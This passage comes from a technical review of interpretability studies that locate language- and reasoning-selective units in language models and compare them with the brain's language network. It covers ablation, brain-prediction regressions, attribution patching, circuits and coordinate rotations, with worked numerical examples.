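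The p-values are only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. The paper's other statistics suggest that the test compared ten scores for language units with thirty for random units, without matching scores from the same model. The three random scores from each model are not independent, which can exaggerate the evidence. Differences between models also add to the noise, which can hide a real effect. A paired comparison within each model would avoid both problems.

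The localizer did not guarantee this advantage, because the brain data contain no non-words. A unit that responded equally to every sentence could pass the localizer with a very high t-value but be useless for predicting which sentences produce a stronger brain response.

The Tuckute result is the more convincing of the two. Every sentence has six words and stands alone, and each participant read the sentences in a different random order, so word count, position in a passage and slow drift cannot easily explain the advantage. But the data contain only one number per sentence, so they can test whether the units predict how strongly the language network responds overall, not how the response varies within it.

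In both datasets, the units' location in the model could have affected the results. As in the ablations, the random units did not come from the same blocks as the language units, and some blocks may predict brain responses better than others.

### Why large sets tie

A regression can combine many weak signals into a strong one. Suppose the brain responds to some feature z of a sentence, such as how unusual its wording is, and each unit's value is w times z plus independent noise, with z and the noise both having a variance of 1. The best weighted combination of k such units correlates with z at

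√(kw² / (1 + kw²))

Suppose w is 0.5 for selected units and 0.1 for random ones, and that z itself correlates with the noisy brain recording at 0.40. Multiplying the two correlations gives the expected score:

| Number of units | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 1,310 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

With 40 units, the selected set predicts much better than the random set. With 1,310, both sets contain nearly all the information about z, although each random unit is as weak as before. The two sets can therefore tie at 1% even if individual selected units are much more informative than random ones. A tie also means that the information is not confined to the language units, since a large enough random sample of the model's units contains it too.

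In practice, regressions estimate their weights from a few hundred sentences, so extra units also add error. A large selected set may contain the same coordinate from many blocks. Random units are less redundant, which would help narrow the gap in prediction accuracy between them and the selected units.

### An untrained network with language-selective units

A year earlier, largely the same team had applied the language localizer to untrained networks. In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) built SUMA from a single piece of a transformer. SUMA rescales the token vectors and passes them through an attention step with 512 heads, which are parallel copies of the step with different weights. It applies both operations twice, using the same weights each time. All its weights are random, and it has no MLP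 and no information about word order beyond what attention provides.

The team selected the 4,096 most language-selective values in SUMA and in several GPT2 and LLaMA-2 models, trained and untrained. They recorded activations at several points inside each block, not only at its output. The selection was loose for SUMA because the model is so small. If the team recorded both operations in both passes, the localizer kept a quarter of the 16,384 available values.

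The team used five datasets: the Pereira and Tuckute data, fMRI recordings of five people listening to stories (Blank), recordings from electrodes on the brain surface of five people reading single sentences (Fedorenko), and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* (Wehbe). They designed SUMA using the Pereira, Blank and Fedorenko data and kept the Tuckute and Wehbe data for testing. The table shows the correlations for some of the models.

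| Model | Pereira | Blank | Fedorenko | Tuckute | Wehbe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, trained | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT2-XL, untrained | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, trained | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, untrained | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| SUMA, untrained | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
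| Noise ceiling | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | |

SUMA had the highest average of all the models, and on three datasets it scored well above the supposed ceiling. AlKhamissi and colleagues say the ceiling is too low because it comes from predicting one person's noisy data from other people's noisy data, while a model's activations contain no measurement noise. That is reasonable, but SUMA is a random network, and its score on the Blank recordings was nearly three times the ceiling. It is hard to believe that it scored so high because it processes language as human brains do.

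Slow drift could explain much of this score. For each scan in the Blank data, the model received the text of the last 32 scans, so its inputs for neighbouring scans were almost identical. The paper mentions ten cross-validation splits but not whether they kept neighbouring scans together. The Fedorenko scores are also doubtful, since the team found that untrained models aligned well with those data even when given random tokens. On the Tuckute data, where drift and position matter least, all the trained models scored higher (0.29 to 0.37) than the untrained ones (0.13 to 0.23), as we would expect. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data (2022)* likewise found that training consistently improved the brain scores of three types of model.

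Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position fully accounted for untrained GPT2-XL's score on the Pereira data. The SUMA team repeated the analysis with its own model, SUMA, and found that the two features explained only a small part of the score. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and measurements differed. Feghhi and colleagues summed activations over a sentence's tokens, so the total can reflect the sentence's length, and GPT2-XL gives each position its own vector. The SUMA team measured only the last token, and its model has no position vectors.

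### How random weights become selective

SUMA's localized units also reproduced the brain's pattern of responses to sentences, scrambled words and the two kinds of Jabberwocky. Randomly chosen units did not show this pattern, and localized units did not show it either when the team replaced the usual tokenizer with one that treats every word as a single token.

The effect of the tokenizer suggests that the selectivity comes from differences in which tokens the two conditions contain. With random weights, attention roughly averages the tokens so far, and the team found that a plain average aligned with the brain nearly as well. Suppose a coordinate is 2 for the token "the", and its values for all other tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If every sentence has one "the" among ten tokens and the non-word lists have none, the coordinate will average 0.2 for sentences and 0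 for non-words. With 240 texts per condition, its t-value will be about 7. The preference will also hold for new sentences, since they too contain "the".

A unit can therefore pass the localizer, keep its preference on new stimuli and contribute to the brain's four-condition pattern without any learning. Evidence that a trained model has developed a specialised language system has to come from differences between it and an untrained copy. One such difference is that 16 localized units were enough to show the human pattern in the trained GPT2-XL, while the untrained version needed a large number. Another is that most of the selected units were in the last layers of the trained models but were scattered with little apparent structure in the untrained ones.

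Random features can still be useful as input to a trained model. A single transformer block trained on top of SUMA reached a perplexity of 22 with the localized units as input, 30 with SUMA's final output, and 60 with the raw tokens. With two trained blocks, the perplexities were 17, 21 and 20, in the same order.

### Alignment during training

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, studied how brain alignment changes as a model is trained. They ran the language localizer on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 34 released copies of each saved throughout training, and measured alignment on five datasets. They adopted stricter train-test splits, holding out whole topics of the Pereira data, which halved the scores of trained models. Untrained models lost even more, but still scored about half as high as trained ones.

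Alignment stayed at the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens of training, rose sharply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off for the remaining 290 billion or so. Larger models did not align better when the team used the same number of units from each.

The team compared this curve with two groups of benchmarks. BLiMP and SyntaxGym measure formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules. The other six measure functional competence, which includes world knowledge and everyday reasoning. Formal scores predicted alignment better than functional scores did, and the team concluded that the human language network mainly encodes formal structure.

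The data don't fully support that conclusion. Formal scores and alignment both rise early and then flatten, while functional scores keep rising, so any other skill that models acquire early would match the alignment curve about as well. Alignment also rose before formal competence did, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that formal competence drives alignment. The team suggests that the benchmarks may miss gradual progress because they only count right and wrong answers. Testing this would require a continuous measure, such as the difference in probability between the two sentences of a BLiMP pair.

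The timing helps separate learned alignment from the alignment an untrained network already has. Any alignment due to the architecture and tokenizer is present before training, so the rise between 128 million and 8 billion tokens must come from learning.

### Lesions in multilingual models

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* combines ablation with brain prediction but does not use a localizer, which would compare target and control texts. The team trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese and French, then scored every parameter for each language from its size and gradients, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. These scores estimate which parameters affect the model's predictions, not which parts of the model respond more to language. The team added the scores for the three languages and called the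 top 1% of parameters the core. For each language, they also selected the 1% of parameters whose importance ranked highest relative to the other two languages.

The team zeroed each set in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used the models' final layer to predict the brain responses of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes: 49 native speakers of English, 35 of Chinese and 28 of French. Zeroing the core reduced the average correlation across the brain by 60%. The loss was consistent in French listeners but smaller than in English and Chinese ones. The French data came from a different make of scanner, and the intact models predicted them less well in some regions, so the smaller loss may not be due to the language.

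Zeroing parameters specific to one language did less damage, and in the example model it mostly affected predictions for listeners who spoke that language. The English and French lesions each affected predictions for English and French listeners more than for Chinese listeners, while the Chinese lesion had weaker effects on the other two groups. The paper attributes this to English and French being more closely related. The choice of texts might also contribute. The only French training texts were *L'Étranger* and *Les Misérables*, so some "French" parameters could reflect those books.

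The core lesion is less informative than its size suggests. In one model it raised perplexity from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million, and any measure that depends on a working model would fall after that. The paper acknowledges this problem and proposes smaller lesions and comparisons between lesions that harm the model's predictions equally. It is more surprising that about 40% of the correlation survived. An untrained model achieves a similar share in the Pythia study, so the surviving correlation may come from simple properties of the input, such as how many words the listener hears per second. The language-specific lesions are better evidence, because the models still worked and the effect depended on which language the listener spoke.

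### Prediction alongside ablation

A unit whose ablation harms the model may not help predict brain responses, and vice versa. For example, an outlier dimension may be essential to the model, but if its value is nearly the same for every sentence, it cannot help predict which sentences produce a stronger brain response. A unit that duplicates information found elsewhere in the model may predict brain responses well even though ablating it does not impair the model.

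The small-set result is therefore some evidence against the outlier objection to the language localizer. If the 11 to 64 most selective units were mainly steady outliers, they should have predicted brain responses worse than random units did, but they predicted them better. The argument is not conclusive, because an outlier dimension that tracks word frequency could vary between sentences and also predict brain responses.

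Brain prediction cannot replace ablation, because the regression is separate from the model. It can pick up any information that a weighted sum of the units contains, even if the model never uses it. SUMA is the extreme case, since it predicts brain responses but cannot perform any language task that ablation could disrupt.

None of these studies ablated the units that a localizer selected and then measured how well the rest of the model predicted brain responses. An informative experiment would keep the lesion small enough for the model to still work and compare it with ablating random units from the same blocks. It would also need to show that the loss in prediction exceeds what sentence length, position and individual words can explain.

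## Selecting by causal effect instead of response difference

A localizer can give a high t-value to a unit that has no effect on the rest of the model, and researchers only discover this when they ablate the unit. They can instead rank the parts of a model by how much each one changes the answer. Two studies have used this approach to test whether models handle language and reasoning in different places. The first found weak evidence of a division, and the second found four fairly separate groups of neurons, one for language and three for different kinds of reasoning.

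### Attribution patching

The method needs pairs of inputs with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". An experimenter runs the model on the plural version, replaces one MLP neuron's value with its value from the singular version, and measures how far the model's preference for "are" over "is" drops. Researchers call this kind of swap "activation patching". They usually measure the preference as the difference between the two words' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

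Testing neurons one at a time takes a separate run for each, and a large model can have over two million MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect of neuron i = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × gᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's value on the original input and zᵢ′ is its value on the alternative. The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's value changes. Two ordinary runs of the model give the values, and one backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives all the gradients.

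The next table gives invented values for two neurons.

| Neuron | Value for "keys" | Value for "key" | Response difference | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If both neurons are equally noisy, A's t-value will be ten times B's, so a localizer would rank A far higher. But the answer hardly depends on A's value, and B's estimated effect is five times A's.

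### When the estimate is wrong

The formula assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. Suppose the model's preference for "are" rises one-for-one with a neuron's value until that value reaches 1, then stays level. If the neuron is at 3 for the plural input and 0 for the singular one, replacing the 3 with 0 lowers the preference by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

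In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching can miss important components for two reasons, although it still outperformed the other fast methods they tested. Its accuracy also varies between models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes the estimates as accurate for one task in GPT-2 but predicts large errors for the same task in Pythia-410M. Within a model, the error can be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

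One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the example above, the gradient is 0 as the neuron's value falls from 3 to 1, then 1 as the value falls to 0. The average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying it by the difference of 3 in the neuron's value gives the correct effect of 1.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues, who raised the outlier objection to the language localizer, used integrated gradients to find circuits. A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can perform a task about as well as the whole model. In their main analysis, each circuit is a set of edges, the connections that carry the output of one attention head or MLP to a later one.

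To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original input but fill every edge outside the circuit with its value from the alternative input. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

F = (m_circuit − m_alternative) / (m_model − m_alternative)

Each m measures the preference for the right answer, for example the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. Suppose m is 0.80 for the intact model, −0.80 when every edge takes its value from the alternative input, and 0.56 for the circuit. Then F = 1.36 / 1.60 = 0.85.

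This tests sufficiency, whereas ablating a localizer's units only tests whether those units are necessary. Researchers can also test a circuit found for one task on another task's inputs, which gives its cross-task faithfulness. A value of 0.11 would mean the circuit recovers 11% of the model's performance on the second task.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna's team studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks were formal, meaning they tested knowledge of a language's rules and word meanings. For example, the model had to give the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The other five were functional and required the model to reason or recall facts. In one, it had to say which object was in a particular box. For each task, the team added edges in order of estimated effect until the circuit's faithfulness reached 85%.

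They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share 200 have an overlap of 200/1,800, or about 0.11.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

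The formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the functional ones. If models had a language network like the brain's, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with functional circuits. The two most similar circuits were for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, with a similarity of 0.43.

The circuits did transfer better within each group than between groups. When the team clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. Hanna and colleagues consider transfer a better measure of similarity than overlap, because overlap counts every edge equally, while a circuit's performance on another task depends mostly on the edges with large effects. This is still weak evidence that the formal tasks share one mechanism, since a typical formal circuit recovered only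 slightly more than a tenth of another formal task's performance.

Overlap also depends on circuit size. On average, the subject-verb agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the circuit for recalling an object's colour contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit included every edge of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24.

The functional tasks use English, so their circuits might overlap with the formal ones merely because the model has to read the question. To check this, the team measured how much of each formal circuit lay inside the functional circuits, and found that the functional circuits did not generally contain the formal ones. They also tested two tasks without English: sums such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones, so reading English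 cannot explain all of the overlap.

Every circuit included every MLP in the model, and most of the edges shared by all the circuits ran from one MLP to another. Removing these shared edges at least halved the size of the circuits but only lowered the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10.

### Four groups of neurons

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for finer divisions in larger models. The team included Fedorenko, who led the 2010 localizer study. They used 46 tasks and six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

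The tasks cover four domains. Eight tasks test language, mostly grammatical agreement, and 20 test formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as deciding whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels. Every task consists of minimal pairs whose two prompts have different answers. One pair changes "86 + 15" to "86 + 16", and another changes "Ali just won the competition" to "Ali just lost the competition".

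The team kept only pairs in which both versions had the same number of tokens and the model answered both correctly. They scored each MLP neuron at the last token before the answer and summed its scores over all pairs in a task. They then selected the top 0.1% of neurons, counting only those that supported the right answer. This gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

Using the same overlap measure as Hanna's team, they found an average overlap of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. If the selections are the same size, tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their neurons and tasks in different domains about 6%. Two random selections would share only 0.1%, so the domains are far from completely separate. Part of the excess, however, arises because every domain has most of its neurons in the same middle and late layers.

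To measure the neurons' effects, the team selected them with one task and ablated them during another. The ablation set each neuron to the value it had for the alternative version of the second task's input. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 when they were in different domains.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
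|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has a large influence on the overall result because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 combinations of two tasks from the same domain. If all four domains counted equally, the loss within a domain would average 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and several differ only in whether they have two or three numbers, or use digits or words. It is not surprising that a model uses some of the same neurons for "132 − 129" and for the same kind of problem written out in words. Han and colleagues also report a more informative result, that mathematics and code shared substantially more neurons with each other than mathematics did with physical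 reasoning.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Disabling its neurons did more damage within the domain than outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The paper reports this only in the supplement, while its main text says that the pattern holds in every domain.

The pattern holds in each of the six models. Their losses ranged from 18.2 to 26.4 points within domains and from 2.1 to 3.8 points across domains. These losses average 23.5 and 2.7 points, slightly different from the main result, probably because some models were not accurate enough to be tested on every task.

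### The size of the effect

Swapping in values from the alternative input both removes information and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The team compared this method with two ordinary kinds of ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Alternative values | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
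| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Setting the neurons selected for each domain to zero or to an average lowered accuracy in the other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. The division between domains therefore doesn't depend on swapping, but most of the 25.9-point loss does. Localizer studies set units to zero, so the last column gives the fairest comparison with them.

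The number of neurons matters too. In the next table, the overlaps are averages over all six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally.

| Share selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
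| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

When the top 1% of neurons are selected, as in most localizer studies, the overlap within domains is only about twice the overlap across them. The most specialised neurons are near the top of the ranking, and a larger selection dilutes them with neurons that many tasks use.

### Language neurons that leave reasoning intact

When AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the language localizer's units, several models could no longer produce sensible text. In Han's study, by contrast, ablating the language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by only half a point. In one demonstration, the team zeroed 5% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B and asked it how heat changes a rubber band. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but still reached the right physical conclusions. When the team zeroed its physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote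 grammatical sentences but reached the wrong conclusions.

This result does not show that reasoning would survive the loss of language comprehension, although it resembles the separation between language and thought in people with aphasia. Both versions of a minimal pair are English sentences, so a neuron that helps the model read English may have the same value for both and score zero. The language neurons are therefore mainly ones that help choose between forms such as "stand" and "stands". A model can lose these and still understand a question about rubber bands.

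### GPT-2 and the wording of the tasks

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which might be enough to make a model use the same neurons for them. Han and colleagues tested this first with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. They counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on language, 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. It scored below chance on reasoning because it tended to prefer the same answer for both versions.

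GPT-2's neurons still overlapped more within domains than across them, by 0.37 standard deviations. Without the language tasks, the difference fell to 0.17 and was barely significant. So the three reasoning domains did not separate clearly in a model that couldn't do the tasks, even though it received the same words.

The paper describes GPT-2's effect as "an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model", but by this measure it is about half the smallest effect in the large models (0.68). The comparison is also limited because, if a model's answer does not depend on which version it receives, attribution patching has little to explain and the selected neurons may be mostly noise. GPT-2 is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six main models. Copies of one large model saved during training would make a better baseline, because researchers could see whether each domain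 separates as the model learns its tasks.

The second control measured how similar the prompts were. The team grouped the tasks by neuron overlap and compared the groups with the four domains, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Grouping by shared vocabulary scored 0.12, by average word meaning 0.36, by sentence meaning 0.39, and by the vectors Qwen2.5-32B assigns to the input tokens 0.04.

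The team also used a regression to test whether two tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than other tasks with equally similar prompts. They did, by 0.38 standard deviations after controlling for shared vocabulary but only 0.14 after controlling for sentence meaning. Without either control, the difference was at least 0.68 in every model. These figures are not exactly comparable, because the regression used overlaps averaged over the models, but they suggest that similarity in meaning could account for much of the pattern. Domain and meaning are hard to separate statistically, since questions about physics are bound to resemble one another.

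### Model size and ability

Han's team found separate groups for reasoning, while studies of response contrasts have mostly had mixed or negative results. Han's team used larger models than AlKhamissi and colleagues did, but size does not explain the difference in results well. Jamaa and colleagues tested models with up to 90 billion parameters and found no specialised units on average. Among the six models Han's team tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed a weaker division than either of the 32-billion-parameter models.

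How well the intact model does on the test may matter more. Han's team used only questions that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy had plenty of room to fall. Several of the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested on MATH scored close to chance even when intact.

### MLP neurons and larger components

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give the best evidence that the choice of component matters. They used the same attribution methods, tasks and models to select either MLP neurons or whole attention heads and MLPs. They then zeroed each task's selection and compared the loss on that task with the average loss from zeroing the other tasks' selections.

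For heads and MLPs, the difference was 0.7 points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another. For MLP neurons, the same two methods gave differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. All five models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters, which is more evidence that specialised neurons don't require a large model.

Localizer units fall between these two kinds of component because each is a single number that combines contributions from many blocks. Hanna's team repeated their analysis with single coordinates of the output vectors of heads and MLPs, which are closer to localizer units. Formal tasks again transferred better to other formal tasks than to functional ones, so output coordinates can reveal at least the broad division between formal and functional tasks.

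One problem with selecting single neurons is that the important ones vary from one question to the next. Li and Subramani found that only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example were selected for at least half of the task's examples. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons by their importance to reasoning on each half of a dataset, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.06. Scoring groups of about 100 neurons instead raised the correlation to 0.78.

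These results don't necessarily contradict Han's. Most neurons have almost no effect on a given task, so their order in a full ranking is largely noise even if the few at the top are stable. But Han and colleagues do not report how much the selections from two halves of the same task overlap. An overlap of 12.9% between related tasks would look low if that figure were 90%, but would be close to the maximum possible if it were 20%.

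### Minimal pairs

Unlike the two conditions in a localizer's contrast, neither version of Han's minimal pairs requires more reasoning than the other. Adding 86 and 15, for example, takes the same kind of calculation as adding 86 and 16. This difference is more basic than how closely the pairs are matched, since the texts of GameBeliefs, the most effective theory of mind localizer, were also closely matched.

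A localizer would therefore miss many of the neurons that attribution patching finds in these pairs. Suppose a neuron's value is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and each increase of 1 raises the logit of "are" by 0.2 relative to "is". The table shows the neuron's scores when the original sentence has a plural subject and when it has a singular one.

| Original sentence | Response difference | Gradient for the right answer | Estimated effect |
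|---|---|---|---|
| plural | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| singular | −2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| average | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If half of the originals are plural, the neuron's average response difference is zero, so a localizer would not select it. But its estimated effect is positive in both cases because the right answer changes along with the response.

Conversely, a neuron that becomes more active as sums get harder could rank highly in the arithmetic localizer but score near zero in attribution patching with pairs of equal difficulty. A localizer finds units that are more active during a process, while attribution patching with these pairs finds neurons whose values help decide between two answers.

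### The selection rule on the same models

No published study appears to have compared the two selection rules for reasoning domains on the same models. The closest comparison is for Chinese and English. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) ranked MLP neurons by activation times gradient, zeroed the top neurons for each language, and measured how well the model predicted sentences in both. This rule uses the activation itself instead of a difference between two inputs, but that may have little effect on the ranking. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared the two versions in one syntactic circuit and found that they ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of the top 1,024.

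With the gradient rule, zeroing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Wu's team then ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the languages and reported results for nine models. With this ranking, zeroing each language's neurons harmed that language significantly more than the other in seven of the nine. The paper describes this as a reversal of the asymmetry, although the two counts are equal.

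The selection rule clearly affects the conclusion, but ranking by causal effect did not always find more specialised neurons. For English, ranking by response worked better. Each language had only 44 test sentences, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives stronger support for using gradients. In its causal tests, groups of neurons selected with gradients covered substantially more of the models' behaviour than groups selected by activation alone. But the activation-only selection ranked neurons by the size of their activation, not its difference between two conditions, so the comparison did not test a localizer.

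Gradient-based rankings can also disagree with each other. Li and Subramani's two attribution methods selected sets of MLP neurons with an overlap of only 0.16 for the same task. The neurons that researchers select by causal effect therefore depend on how they estimate that effect.

### How far the neurons had to generalise

The studies also differ in how closely the test resembled the material used for selection. Han's team selected neurons with short questions and tested them on others with a similar format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units with simple sums, then tested them on the much more varied problems in MATH. A neuron that helps a model add two numbers may do little for a geometry problem whose main difficulty is choosing the right approach. Researchers could test Han's arithmetic neurons on MATH to find out how much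 this matters.

The two approaches disagree most clearly about arithmetic, where their studies used different contrasts, components and tests. They conflict less on social and physical reasoning. Han's social reasoning result was not significant, which fits the mixed results of the theory of mind localizers, and none of those localizer studies tested physical reasoning.

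## How far selected units resemble brain regions

AlKhamissi and colleagues call the units that their language localizer selects a model's "language network", after the network in the human brain. The name rests on an argument from analogy:

1. The same contrast, sentences against non-words, picks out voxels in a brain and units in a model.
2. Both respond to new kinds of text in a similar order, most to sentences and least to scrambled Jabberwocky.
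3. Damage to either one causes a language deficit.
4. The selected units therefore form a network comparable to the brain's.

AlKhamissi and colleagues cautiously suggest that brains and models may share computations as well as representations. Their argument is weaker the more likely its premises would be in a model with nothing like a language network. The first premise would hold even in such a model, because top-k selection always returns some units. The second is less trivial, but an untrained network can also produce the brain's response pattern. The third would hold for any units that a model needs to process text at all.

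The argument also assumes that a unit in a model is a suitable counterpart to a voxel in a brain.

### Voxels and units

A voxel's signal combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a unit's activation is a single number. Pooling can turn a faint preference into a strong one. Suppose each of 100,000 neurons responds 0.01 standard deviations more to sentences than to non-words, and their noise is independent. Averaging them divides the noise by √100,000, or about 316, so the difference becomes about 3.2 standard deviations of the averaged signal. Real neurons share some of their noise, which makes the gain smaller. Pooling can also hide preferences, since a voxel may show no difference if half its neurons prefer sentences and half prefer non-words.

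A model whose units were like the neurons in the first example would appear to have no language network, because a localizer tests each unit separately.

Two voxels are also separate pieces of tissue, whereas the 131,072 units in the example model are only 4,096 coordinates, each counted 32 times.

### The same model in other coordinates

A more basic difference is that the coordinates of a model's block outputs are partly arbitrary. Rotating them and adjusting the weights to match changes the units but leaves the model's output the same for every input.

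Suppose a block's output has only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the next block uses only x₁. Rotating the output by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

The next block can recover x₁ as (y₁ + y₂)/√2. For example, if x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, then y₁ is 1.41 and y₂ is 2.83. Their sum divided by √2 is 3, so the next block does exactly what it did before.

The localizer gives a different result, however. Suppose x₁ averages 2 for sentences and 0 for non-words, while x₂ averages 0 for both. If each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 240 texts per condition, the t-values are:

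| Version of the model | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.9 | 0 |
| Rotated | 15.5 | 15.5 |

The original has one language-selective unit and one with no preference, while the rotated version has two equally selective units. Setting x₁ to zero in the original removes everything the next block uses, but setting y₂ to zero in the rotated version leaves y₁/√2, which equals (x₁ − x₂)/2, so half of the signal survives. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore differ in which units are selective and in how much a lesion harms them.

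The effect can be much larger in a real model. If a rotation spread x₁ evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each would receive 1/64 of it. A t-value of 21.9 would then fall to about 0.3, assuming equal and independent noise in every coordinate and no other preferences. The model would process sentences as well as before, but hardly any of its units would show a clear preference.

Outlier dimensions depend on the coordinates too. A rotation could turn a single value of 50 into 4,096 values of about 0.8. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove outliers so that models can run on 4-bit numbers. Researchers could also test the outlier objection by repeating the language localizer and the ablations on a rotated model, which would behave the same but have no outlier dimensions.

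### Conditions for an exact rotation

The rescaling before each attention and MLP step limits which changes of coordinates are possible. Many models divide by the vector's root mean square, which depends only on its length. A rotation preserves length. In the example, 3² + 1² and 1.41² + 2.83² are both 10, apart from rounding. Doubling x₁ alone would change the length by a different factor for each text, and fixed weights could not correct for that. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) gives the general argument that normalization allows rotations and reflections but not arbitrary linear changes.

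The rescaling step usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these factors can be merged into the weights that follow, which makes the rotation exact.

Some models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which breaks the symmetry by first subtracting the average of all the coordinates. In the example, LayerNorm would turn (2, 0) into (1, −1) before rescaling, but it would turn the rotated vector (1.41, 1.41) into (0, 0) and erase the signal. *SliceGPT* (2024) restores the symmetry by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which gives an equivalent model that only rescales by the root mean square.

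*ARO* (2026) notes that the token vectors, every layer and the final output step must also share the same rotation, because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. A coordinate in one block therefore corresponds to the same coordinate in every other block, a link that two unrelated places in the brain don't have.

### Why some coordinates still matter

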